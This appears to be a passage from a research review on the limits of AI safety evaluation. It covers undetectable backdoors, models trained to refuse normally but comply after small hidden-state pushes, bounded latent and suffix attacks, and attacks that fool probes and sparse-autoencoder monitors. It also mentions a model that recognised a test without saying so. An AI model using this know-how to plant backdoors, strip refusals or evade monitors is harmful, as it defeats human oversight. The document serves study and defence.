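Models given outcome-only training often gave every move nearly the same estimate or left the estimates out, so the final choice had little to depend on. The moves that stayed the same therefore probably don't reflect error correction. The higher figure is partly a direct result of training that rewarded the model for following its estimates. It also means that anyone who can tamper with the estimates can change almost every move.

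The researchers found a similar pattern on school maths with a much smaller model. After outcome-only training, accuracy was 76.0%, and the answer matched the conclusion of the written reasoning in 62.1% of cases. After process supervision, accuracy was about the same, at 76.3%, but the answer matched the reasoning's conclusion in 88.9% of cases.

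## Can two models pass the same safety tests and differ inside?

Kim and colleagues trained chess models in two ways that gave almost the same accuracy, but the models reacted very differently when the researchers corrupted the models' reasoning. Safety tests can miss a similar difference, because two models may refuse the same harmful requests even though one would comply after a much smaller disturbance than the other.

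### Different weights, same outputs

The simplest example is a network with two layers and one weight in each, so its output for an input x is w₂ · w₁ · x.

| Network | w₁ | w₂ | Hidden value for x = 1 | Output for x = 1 | Output after adding 0.1 to both weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.21 |
| B | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 2.02 |

Both networks return their input unchanged, so no set of test inputs can distinguish them. But the same small error in the weights makes A's output 21% too large and B's 102% too large.

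Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for two-layer linear networks. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices, then for any invertible matrix Q:

(W₂ · Q⁻¹) · (Q · W₁) = W₂ · W₁

Each Q gives different hidden states but the same outputs. The networks that best withstand random errors in their weights have the smallest sum of squared hidden values and squared second-layer weights. That sum is 2 for network A and about 100 for network B.

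ReLU networks can also change internally while still giving the same answers. Braun and colleagues trained one to read handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden states for 1,024 pictures, displayed together, looked like two elephants. The network still assigned every training picture to the same digit as before.

Some internal differences are only differences of scale. Raising the hidden value by 6% makes both A and B return 1.06. Researchers who compare models by changing their hidden states therefore often set the size of the change as a percentage of the hidden state's usual length.

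A and B agree on every possible input. To pass the same tests, two language models need to agree only on the prompts that a tester tries, which leaves much more room for hidden differences. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates that if a model misbehaves on a share ε of the prompts from which a tester draws, the chance that m random prompts all miss the problem is (1 − ε)ᵐ. When ε is 1 in 10,000, a test of 200 prompts misses the problem 98% of the time, and a tester needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

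More prompts don't help if the test can never reach the situations in which the model fails. Liu shows in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* that a safe and an unsafe system can produce identical test records in this case. To certify the system for use, the tester needs further evidence or an assumption that connects the tested situations to the untested ones.

### Planted behaviour that queries cannot find

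A dishonest trainer can make finding bad behaviour far harder than finding a rare prompt. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount.

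The method uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The company builds this check into the classifier, which treats part of each application as a message and part as a possible signature. Ordinary applications contain no valid signature, so the classifier handles them as before. A valid signature switches the answer to whatever the company wants.

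The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the clean and altered classifiers differ, so it has practically no chance of finding the planted behaviour, no matter how many applications it tries. The proof works for any classifier, but it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse.

This guarantee covers people who query the model. Someone who reads the weights could see the checking procedure, but still could not produce an input that triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues give another version that hides the change even from people who can see all the weights, but it works only for networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that this proof doesn't apply to pre-trained models, whose weights follow no known distribution.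 The paper also mentions a construction for language models, but it uses a kind of cryptography that is too slow for practical use.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a result for deeper networks whose first layer is random and fixed and whose later layers meet certain limits. Their planted secret instead lets the trainer find pairs of distinct inputs to which the network gives unusually similar outputs. They also report a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. In one of the 2022 constructions for visible weights, people without the secret can efficiently find manipulations that work better than the trainer's own.

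*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data can't get cryptographic protection of this kind. If training on a set of labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. The defender must first obtain examples that contain the trigger, which may be the hard part. The proof covers working out the trigger rule, but not detecting whether a model has a backdoor.

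Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network can be turned into a slightly deeper one that gives the same output for every input but that gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot change. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. The new network is redundant enough that changing any single weight has no effect, so every gradient is zero and training leaves the weights as they are. Someone who only queries the two networks therefore cannot tell them apart, though they could by trying to train both further.

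### Three models that refuse and give way

In June 2026, researchers built language models with a weakness of this general kind. They started from three small open models that refuse most harmful requests: Gemma 2 2B from Google, Llama 3.2 3B from Meta and Qwen 2.5 3B from Alibaba. They wanted altered versions that behave like the originals in normal use but comply with harmful requests after a small, known change to the hidden state.

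The researchers train one model under two conditions. When the model runs normally, training rewards it for refusing harmful requests and for keeping its token probabilities close to the original's. When the software adds a fixed change to the hidden state at a middle layer, training rewards it for complying. The change is 6% as long as the average hidden state at that layer. The researchers call the resulting models dissociated models, because their visible behaviour no longer reflects how close they are to harmful behaviour.

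They aimed to demonstrate an audit gap between observation and intervention. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, also use the term "audit gap", but for the difference between the access that regulations assume and the access that outside auditors actually have.

### What the tests without intervention found

The researchers first tested the models without disturbing them. They used 60 direct harmful requests, 15 requests disguised with simple jailbreak wording, and 25 harmless ones. Each cell gives the original model's result, then the dissociated model's.

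| Test | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with direct harmful requests | 0% → 0% | 1.7% → 0% | 13.3% → 5.0% |
| Complied with disguised harmful requests | 6.7% → 0% | 0% → 33.3% | 20.0% → 26.7% |
| Answered harmless requests | 96% → 96% | 96% → 96% | 100% → 96% |
| Probe's score gap | 0.995 → 0.994 | 0.997 → 0.995 | 0.989 → 0.988 |

All six models also answered seven simple factual questions correctly. The figures compare overall rates, so the two versions of a model may word their refusals differently.

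The last row comes from a probe that reads hidden states in the middle layers while the model processes a response. The researchers trained it on each original model to distinguish refusals from harmful answers, then applied it unchanged to the dissociated version. It gives each response a score between 0 and 1, and the gap is the average score for harmful answers minus the average for refusals. The probe separated the two kinds of response almost perfectly in every model, so the dissociated models' scores did not look unusual.

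The researchers conclude that no static test consistently separates the dissociated models from their originals, but the evidence for this is weakest on the disguised requests. The dissociated Llama complied with five of the 15, and its original complied with none. In a paired test, the probability of a split at least that uneven occurring by chance is 0.0625, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers treat the split as sampling variation because Gemma's difference was in the opposite direction, but that difference was a single prompt. If the same pattern had continued over 30 prompts, Llama's split would have been ten to none and the probability about 0.002.

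### What happened when the researchers intervened

A latent intervention is a bounded change to a model's hidden states, made to see how its behaviour changes. The researchers used three kinds and also fine-tuned the models on harmful data. A separate language model judged whether each response complied with the harmful request.

| Intervention | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded attack: compliance | 3% → 54% | 9% → 86% | 48% → 82% |
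| Random change of matched size: compliance | 1% → 0% | 5% → 1% | 12% → 7% |
| Steering at the target layer: compliance | 0% → 96% | 8% → 83% | 17% → 88% |
| Hidden states copied into the original: compliance | 0% → 17% | 2% → 55% | 13% → 43% |
| Fine-tuning steps to 80% compliance | 10 → 5 | 16.7 → 5 | 25 → 5 |
| The same with unrelated harmful data | 20 → 13.3 | 11.7 → 5 | 18.3 → 5 |

The bounded attack is the strongest evidence. For each of 100 harmful requests, a search looks for the change δ to the hidden state that most encourages the model to begin a compliant answer:

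maximise log p( compliant opening | h + δ ), subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

The limit ε equals the size of the change used in training, but the search isn't given the direction of that change. So it could have failed if the models responded only to that exact change.

The matched random control applies a change of the same size as the attack but in a random direction. If random changes caused as much compliance as the attack, the model would just be fragile. Compliance under random changes never exceeded 12%, so the direction mattered. The comparison with the original model is just as necessary, because a thorough search may break any model. The search broke the original Qwen on 48% of requests, so the contrast between the attacked and original models is weakest for Qwen among the three.

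A random direction is a weak control, though. Gemma's hidden state has 2,304 numbers per token, and a random direction in a space that large is nearly at right angles to any particular one. Typically only 1/√2304, or 1/48, of its length lies along the compliance direction, so a random push of 6% includes a push of only about 0.13% towards compliance.

The random control rules out general fragility, but it can't show that only a push towards harm would work. A stricter control would push towards a meaningful trait unrelated to harm. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that pushing Qwen 14B towards "self-awareness" raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42%. The effect of such pushes correlated with how much they overlapped the direction associated with refusal, and removing the overlapping part reduced the effect.

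### Steering, copying and fine-tuning

Steering uses one fixed direction for all prompts, so it needs no search. The researchers found the direction by comparing the original model's hidden states with those of a third version they had trained to be openly harmful. They then pushed hidden states in that direction at different layers and strengths on 24 prompts.

With a 6% push at layer 13 of 26, the dissociated Gemma complied with 23 of the 24 prompts, and its compliance did not increase when the push was applied at any other layer. Llama responded at three neighbouring layers and Qwen at four. Training had taught the models to respond to this kind of push, so the researchers treat steering at the target layer as confirmation rather than independent evidence. The strength of the push also matters, since a random push of 24%, four times as large, made the dissociated Qwen comply with 92% of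 the prompts.

Activation patching copies hidden states from one model into another. The researchers ran 60 harmful prompts through each dissociated model, saved its hidden states at the target layer, and copied them into the original model at the same layer. The original model's later layers then produced the response. As a control, they copied the original's own states back into it.

The copied states made the original models comply with 17% to 55% of the prompts, compared with 0% to 13% in the control, and nearly all the responses were coherent. The hidden state at the middle layer must therefore already contain much of what leads to a harmful answer. In the dissociated model, something after that layer turns this state back into a refusal, which the original's later layers often fail to do.

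Measurements at the last token of the prompt fit this explanation. The researchers placed each hidden state on a scale where 0 is the original model's average and 1 is the openly harmful model's average. The dissociated models scored 0.98 or 0.99 at the target layer, even on prompts they then refused. By the last layer, their scores fell to 0.10 for Gemma, 0.41 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen. A targeted push at the middle layer raised these final scores to 0.52, 0.92 and 0.90, while a random push hardly changed them.

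These measurements also show that the dissociated models are not well hidden from everyone with white-box access. The probe missed the difference because it reads the response, while the unusual hidden states occur at the end of the prompt. The researchers argue that an auditor who only observes could not have measured this difference, because the scale requires an openly harmful model. But an auditor who has the original could compare the two models' hidden states at that position and see a large shift without any scale. Harmless fine-tuning moves hidden states too, so the shift alone would not prove a weakness, but it would be a good reason to look further. (What probes can and can't establish in general is a larger subject.)

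Fine-tuning changes the weights instead of the hidden states. The researchers trained each model on harmful answers in three runs, checking it every five steps. On the main data, the dissociated models reached 80% compliance by the first check in all nine runs, so they may have needed fewer than five steps. They also reached 80% before the originals on unrelated harmful data, although the dissociated Gemma took longer there, averaging 13.3 steps. The originals took only slightly longer than the dissociated models, and none averaged more than 25 steps.

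### The Latent Vulnerability Score

A success rate records whether a push worked but not how large it had to be. The researchers therefore defined a Latent Vulnerability Score, which measures how much safety a model loses for a given size of push. For one prompt and one layer:

LVS = max( 0, S(y) − S(y′) ) / ( log(1 + ‖δ‖₂) + 0.0001 )

S is a harmlessness score from a separate model, with higher values for safer text. The response without a push is y, and the response with it is y′. The numerator is therefore the loss of harmlessness, or zero if the push makes the response safer or leaves its score unchanged.

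The denominator grows with the length of the push δ, so a model scores higher if a shorter push does the same damage. The logarithm keeps a few very long pushes from dominating the results, and the small constant prevents division by a number close to zero. If harmlessness falls by 0.7, for example, the LVS is about 1.0 for a push of length 1 and about 0.29 for a push of length 10.

The median score across the prompts at the target layer rose from 0.22 to 0.56 for Gemma, from 0.23 to 0.71 for Llama and from 0.08 to 0.22 for Qwen. These scores are 2.5 to 3.1 times those of the original models, with a smaller push than in the bounded attack.

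A low LVS can mean that a model is robust or that it is already thoroughly unsafe, because an openly harmful model has no harmlessness left to lose and scores near zero. The length of δ also depends on the scale of a model's hidden states and the length of the prompt, so the researchers compare scores only between versions of the same model. At the first layer, the dissociated Llama scored 25.4, which they attribute to the scale of the numbers there and not to a real weakness.

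The harmlessness score is another source of error. After a push at one of Qwen's last layers, the median LVS was 0.000, but the language model that judged compliance classified 25% of the responses as harmful. Qwen's overall result is also uncertain. The researchers subtracted the original model's LVS from the dissociated model's for each prompt. The typical difference was 0.035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.22, which includes zero. For Gemma and Llama, the interval was clearly above zero.

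### Do such models occur without being built?

The dissociated models prove that an audit gap can exist, but they can't show how common it is, because the researchers trained them to have one. From the versions saved during training that still refused reliably, the researchers picked the one with the widest difference between normal and pushed behaviour. The models also have only 2 to 3 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

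The researchers also looked for the gap in four released models with safety training. For comparison, they tested Dolphin, a version of Llama 3 without the usual refusals. Each percentage is the share of 60 harmful requests that the model complied with.

| Released model | No change | Bounded attack | Random change | Steering, 6% push | Random 6% push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
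| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B, hardened against such changes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin (Llama 3 8B) | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

Only Qwen 2.5 7B showed a clear difference between a targeted and a random change, and only under steering. It complied with 16 requests after the targeted push, including all eight it complied with after the random one. A difference this one-sided would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The researchers ran several such tests, which makes a single result like this less surprising, but a 12% push gave an even clearer difference. The effect is still far smaller than in the dissociated models.

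The survey leaves out the three original released models, which the researchers also tested. One of them, Qwen 2.5 3B, had a substantial audit gap even though nobody had altered it to have one. It complied with 48% of requests under the bounded attack, 12% after random changes, and 13% when asked directly without any change.

The survey may also have missed weaknesses because it tested one layer per model and estimated the steering direction from 60 harmful and 16 harmless prompts. According to *INSEP* (2026), which studies attacks that remove a model's refusals by deleting one direction, attackers can estimate that direction again from different prompts, another layer or another token position. An auditor who tries only one estimate could therefore miss weaknesses that another estimate would reveal.

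Ordinary training choices can make some models' refusals easier to remove than others'. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that, in a small OLMo model, refusal depends on fewer internal directions when the refusals in the training data begin with the same few words, so an attacker can suppress it more easily by removing one direction. This attack was less effective when the openings were more varied, though according to the paper, variety alone probably wouldn't be a sufficient defence. Two developers could therefore train models that refuse equally often but differ in how easily an attacker can remove the refusals.

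A dishonest publisher can also build a model that misbehaves after a routine change to its weights. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, altered four language models to behave normally as released but misbehave after a user compresses them to save memory or merges them with another model to combine skills. In 137 of 156 combinations of model, change and planted behaviour, the attack succeeded at least 20% of the time. That threshold is low, but users trigger the attack themselves without knowing it, and no attacker needs to be present.

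### Does it matter behind an interface?

Most people use a language model through a website or a programming interface and can't access its hidden states. *INSEP* notes that a company hosting a model can also filter inputs, limit the number of requests, monitor use and withdraw access. So one could object that a weakness inside the model is harmless as long as outsiders can only send text.

The researchers accept part of this. They intend their audit for developers, evaluators with access to the weights, and open models, and they do not claim that prompts alone can exploit the gap. They mainly reply that anyone who downloads an open model can change its weights and hidden states, and that an output filter protects only the service running the filter, not downloaded copies of the model.

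This reply is right about access, but it also implies that the originals' extra robustness does little to stop such an attacker. Someone with the weights can fine-tune any of the three originals to 80% compliance in 25 steps or fewer on average, so the dissociated versions save the attacker at most about 20 steps. The gap matters more to people who rely on the test results, because they would give two models the same safety rating even though one takes much less fine-tuning to make it comply.

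The researchers also tried an attack that changes only the input. For 25 harmful requests, they ran an automatic search for a string of tokens that would make the model comply when added to the prompt. The dissociated Llama complied with 52% of the requests and the original with 16%. In successful runs, the search took a median of 21 steps on the dissociated Llama and 166 on the original.

The attack is input-only when someone uses it, but the search for the string relies on the model's weights. It would threaten a hosted service if the service ran an open model, since an attacker could prepare the string on a private copy and then send it as ordinary text. The researchers tried this on one model only, and 25 requests leave a wide margin of error. A paired test still gives a probability of only 0.004 that chance alone would produce such a difference. (Whether resistance to internal changes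 predicts resistance to other attacks across many models is a separate question.)

The result also casts doubt on how closely the dissociated Llama's outputs match the original's. The dissociated model complied with five of the 15 disguised requests, so its answers may already have shown its weakness. A test that used several hundred disguised requests, or that searched for effective prompts instead of using fixed ones, might have distinguished the two Llama models without access to their hidden states.

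## How far can measurements of a model's internals be trusted?

The dissociated models had unusual hidden states at the end of a harmful prompt, but a probe that read only their responses missed the difference. A tester with access to a model's internals therefore still has to choose the right thing to measure. Even the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produces more than a million hidden-state numbers for a 128-token passage. An internal measurement reduces these to one score or a short list and, like an accuracy score, can leave out the part that matters.

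### Comparing hidden states

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two sets of hidden states are. A tester runs the model on a clean text and on an altered one, and puts each set of hidden states from one layer in a table, with a row for every token and a column for every number in the hidden state. Subtracting each column's average gives the centred tables A and B. Then:

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / ( ‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖ )

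The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of AᵀB compares one column of A with one column of B, and is large when the two columns rise and fall together over the same tokens. The denominator removes the effect of overall size, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

If the hidden state held a single number, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation. For three tokens with clean values of −1, 0 and 1, altered values of −10, 0 and 10 would give a CKA of 1, despite being ten times as large. Altered values of 1, −2 and 1 would give 0.

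Ignoring scale makes sense where scale doesn't affect the output, but it can hide a weakness. Networks A and B from the previous section have hidden values of x and 10x, so their CKA is exactly 1, even though the same small error in the weights does far more damage to B. Centring can also hide a weakness, because if someone adds the same vector to every token's hidden state, subtracting the averages removes it and CKA at that layer stays at 1. Yet adding a fixed vector was enough to undo most of the dissociated models' refusals.

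### Six kinds of damaged text

In *How Perturbations Propagate* (September 2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues combined several internal measurements with two measures of output. They damaged 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and ran them through four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models.

The table gives the results for the smallest GPT-2 with 30% of each passage damaged. Output divergence is the number of edits needed to turn one generated text into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave each token, so a higher value means worse prediction. Undamaged passages have an output divergence of 0 and a negative log-likelihood of 3.917.

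| Damage | Output divergence | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.883 | 7.213 |
| Typing errors | 0.796 | 7.194 |
| Random tokens | 0.577 | 8.569 |
| Random words | 0.569 | 7.376 |
| Synonyms | 0.421 | 5.427 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.387 | 6.016 |

Random tokens and random words change the generated text about equally, but their negative log-likelihoods differ by 1.193, so the model typically gives each token about 3.3 times less probability in the passages with random tokens. Both measures come from the model's output, so this comparison shows only that one output measure can miss a difference that another detects.

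Part of the difference probably comes from the passages. The score seems to include the replacement tokens, which no model could predict. With half of the tokens replaced, the score reaches 10.238, close to the 10.8 that a model would get by giving every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability. Random tokens include many rare fragments, while the random words come only from alphabetic tokens, which may be easier to predict. When the share of random characters rises from 30% to 50%, the score falls from 7.213 to 6.732, even though the generated text moves further from the original.

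Chan and colleagues found that CKA was lowest for random characters and typing errors and stayed comparatively high for shuffled tokens. They also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring states vary. Random tokens raised it most, while heavy character damage lowered it in the early layers. These results suggest that different kinds of damage have different internal effects, but the study didn't test whether the internal scores predict anything that the output scores miss.

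The low CKA for character damage is also partly an artefact. A typing error can split one token into three, which moves every later token two rows down the table, so CKA compares the hidden states of different words. Chan and colleagues cut both tables to 128 rows, which makes them the same size but doesn't realign the words. Only random tokens and shuffling keep the number of tokens fixed.

Different measures can also rank models differently. With 30% random tokens, negative log-likelihood rose by about 0.86 less in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen models, which makes GPT-2 look more robust. But the intrinsic dimension of GPT-2's hidden states changed more, which suggests the opposite. The two families split text into tokens differently, so even the likelihood comparison is rough.

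The best-controlled test compared random tokens with tokens chosen by a gradient-based attack, placed at the same positions. On the smallest GPT-2, the attack raised negative log-likelihood to 11.03 and output divergence to 0.64, compared with 8.52 and 0.57 for random tokens. It also lowered CKA and raised intrinsic dimension, two internal measures, more than random tokens did. Both the internal and output measures showed a larger effect from the attack, so a tester could have found it from the outputs alone.

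All of the damage changed the output. Even the mildest damage, shuffling 5% of the tokens, gave an average output divergence of 0.111. The study therefore doesn't show how these measurements would perform against an attack that leaves the output unchanged, and its small, old models may not behave like current ones.

### Testing what attention heads do

An attention head is one of several parallel units that bring information from earlier tokens into a layer. The smallest GPT-2 has 144. Chan and colleagues scored each head for four roles:

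- A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one.
- A duplicate head attends to an earlier copy of the current token.
- An induction head attends to whatever followed that earlier copy, which helps the model continue a repeated sequence.
- A copying head makes the token it reads more likely to appear in the output.

A role describes what a head does, but not whether the head matters when the text is damaged. Activation patching can test that. The tester saves one head's output on the clean text, puts it in place of the same head's output on the damaged text, and lets the model finish. With O as the chosen output measure:

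recovery = 100% · ( O(patched) − O(damaged) ) / ( O(clean) − O(damaged) )

If negative log-likelihood is 3.90 on the clean text, 8.60 on the damaged text and 8.13 after patching, patching has reversed 10% of the increase. The tokens in both texts must line up, so Chan and colleagues patched only passages with random or shuffled tokens.

The table shows how strongly each role's score correlated, across heads, with how much more widely the head spread its attention on damaged text and with how much patching the head improved negative log-likelihood. Each cell gives the correlation for random tokens first, then for shuffled tokens.

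| Role | Correlation with wider attention | Correlation with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −0.467 / −0.670 | 0.147 / −0.011 |
| Duplicate | 0.218 / 0.559 | 0.163 / 0.247 |
| Induction | 0.571 / 0.609 | −0.153 / −0.017 |
| Copying | 0.134 / 0.248 | 0.736 / 0.603 |

Heads with high induction scores tended to spread their attention more, but restoring them helped no more than restoring other heads. Copying heads did not tend to spread their attention more, but restoring them helped more than restoring other heads. A tester who looked for the most visible change would have picked the wrong heads.

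Patching measures how restoring one head changes the output. The correlation between copying and this effect doesn't show that copying causes it, because a head that copies strongly may have a large influence on the output for other reasons. Chan and colleagues adjusted for each head's layer and the size of its weights, which left correlations of 0.733 and 0.505, but they don't claim a causal link.

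Patching one attention head at a time could also miss a computation that several heads share. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small four-layer language model into simpler parts and found that the parts in attention layers typically span several heads.

### When a disturbance reaches the answer

Hu, Wang and colleagues followed disturbances through much larger models in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (October 2026). They used 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and six rewrites of each. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly but got 193 of those questions' 2,394 rewrites wrong.

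The researchers measured D, the distance between the hidden states for the original and the rewrite at the last token of the prompt. They also measured how much this distance grew between layers 52 and 54:

gain = D(54) / D(52)

They then tried to predict which rewrites would fail. The baseline was the margin, which is the right option's output score minus the highest score among the wrong options on the original question. Since the margin comes from the model's output scores, any improvement on it must come from the hidden states. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

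| Model and questions | Margin alone | Margin, distance and gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU | 0.787 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3-32B, ReClor | 0.956 | 0.926 |

The first two rows are good evidence that hidden states can add information, though the researchers had chosen which layers to use from the same MMLU questions. On ReClor, a separate set of reasoning questions, adding the measurements made the prediction worse. A revised formula reached 0.978, but the researchers developed it after seeing that result, and only 15 of the 604 rewrites had failed. The original formula also predicted a 10.0% failure rate on ReClor, but the true rate was 2.5%.

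The size of a disturbance alone was a weak guide to whether a rewrite failed. Hu and colleagues paired failed and harmless rewrites of the same question, and the failed rewrite moved the hidden state at layer 52 further in only 68% of pairs.

The direction in which the hidden state shifts explains much of the rest. For 72 failed rewrites, the researchers moved the hidden state at layer 54 halfway back towards its value on the original question. This restored the right answer in 51.4% of cases, compared with 2.8% for random pushes of the same length.

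In another test, the researchers kept the distance and gain fixed. They changed only the direction of the part of the disturbance that layers 53 and 54 had added at right angles to the existing disturbance. They took the new direction from another rewrite of the same question that had the opposite outcome. This corrected 33 of 44 wrong answers (75%), compared with about 39% for random directions. The reverse swap turned 34% of right answers into wrong ones, compared with about 1% for random directions. A monitor that recorded only distance and gain would have given the same readings before and after each swap.

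These measurements can't yet serve as an attack detector. They require the original prompt, and the margin also requires the right answer, but a service that receives an altered prompt has neither.

### Concepts from a sparse autoencoder

The individual numbers in a hidden state usually have no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates a hidden state h into a much longer list of features z, most of which are zero, and then back into an approximation ĥ:

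z = φ( W₁ · h + b₁ )

ĥ = W₂ · z + b₂

Training makes ĥ close to h, and the function φ keeps most features at zero. Researchers then label features with concepts by looking at the texts that activate them. A monitor could use the active features as a readable list of what the model is processing.

In *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how easily an attacker can change that list. They studied autoencoders with about 131,000 features for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using 100 pairs of short sentences, each with one sentence about art and one about science. With white-box access, they searched for a few tokens to append to a sentence or a single token to replace.

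| Result | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original top features still on the list, tokens appended | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Original top features still on the list, one token replaced | 15.4% | 20.2% |
| Success at switching a chosen feature on, tokens appended | 55.9% | 63.0% |
| Success at switching a chosen feature off, tokens appended | 91.4% | 82.3% |

For the last two rows, the researchers chose features that differed between the two sentences of a pair. They also tried to switch on the features least active for a sentence but never succeeded, probably because many of these features do not respond to any text.

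Another attack made one sentence's list more like the unrelated sentence's. The two lists initially overlapped by 31.3% on average, and Li and colleagues report that appending tokens increased the overlap by 74.5% for Llama and 68.8% for Gemma. These must be relative increases, since adding them as percentage points would take the average above 100%. That would put the final overlap a little over 50%.

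Li and colleagues checked the effect on the model's own output by having it summarise each sentence before and after the attack. A language model judged that the summary had not changed notably in 93% to 100% of the successful attacks they sampled. This is good evidence that the general meaning survived, but not that the text was identical. The researchers had also used the model's outputs to decide how many tokens they could change, so the high figures partly reflect that choice.

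Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks mainly affect the autoencoder rather than the language model. The unchanged summaries don't fully establish this, because a hidden state can change a lot without changing the answer, as Hu and colleagues found. The autoencoder may have been accurately reflecting a real change in the hidden state. Either way, someone who used the feature list to judge what the sentence was about would be misled.

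### False alarms and false reassurance

An internal monitor raises a false alarm when it reacts to a harmless change. Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are attacks, and a monitor catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless requests. It will raise 99 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms will be real. The operator needs a second check that can sort through the roughly 10,000 flagged requests.

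False reassurance is the opposite of a false alarm: a normal reading when something is wrong. Making a monitor less sensitive can reduce false alarms, but it usually makes false reassurance more likely. Training a probe to resist attack can involve a similar trade-off. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues did this, their probes lost much of their information about which answers were right. Attackers can also fool internal checks by searching for inputs, or training models, that produce normal readings.

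Using several measurements helps if they fail for different reasons. But Chan and colleagues warn that measurements can agree because they share a flaw. For example, a typing error that shifts the tokens will affect every score that compares hidden states row by row.

### Monitors in use

Developers already use internal measurements to monitor their models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal system, followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. Later checks like these can rule out false alarms, but they can't catch a case the probes missed unless they also examine activity the probes did not flag. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits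 are poorly understood.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, has moved towards safety work that could have an effect within 6 to 18 months. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Tools that translate internal activity into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

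*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses two copies of a language model. One is trained to describe a hidden state in words, and the other to rebuild the hidden state from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the two copies could in principle succeed with text that misleads a human reader. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool indicated that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so. The researchers supported this finding with independent methods.

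Noise in the tool can also make a readout wrong. Anthropic's Jacobian lens identifies concepts in a model's middle layers. It measures how the model's output responds to small changes in its hidden states and averages the results over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that very noisy positions corrupted the average. Their new version groups similar hidden states, largely discards the groups that give poor readouts, and filters out spurious words. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, so the older version missed some steps that were present in the model.

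## What would an evaluation have to measure to catch these attacks?

Evaluators who measure the damage directly depend less on internal readings that may be misleading. For most of these attacks, they can do this with a token count, a clock or a set of questions with known answers. Comparing results with and without the attack takes more care, because evaluators have to show that the attack caused the damage and that the answers stayed nearly the same.

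### Test the system that customers use

A model's weights alone don't determine how much time and energy an answer takes. The same model can run with or without speculative decoding, and its experts can be spread across four processors or thirty-two. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues point out that energy and latency attacks depend heavily on a model's design, the processing steps around it and the hardware it runs on. Some attacks, such as those in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026), target the serving software rather than the model.

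Before the test, the evaluator should record the whole set-up, including the versions of the weights and the serving software, the draft model, the placement of experts, the batch size, the reasoning effort, the token limit and the system prompt.

Small errors in setting up a test can change its results considerably. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for robustness tests, corrects bugs in how earlier tools filtered tokens, formatted chats and generated text in batches. These corrections raised attack success rates by up to 28%. Large developers make such mistakes too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, includes revised health scores because the company had misconfigured the original test.

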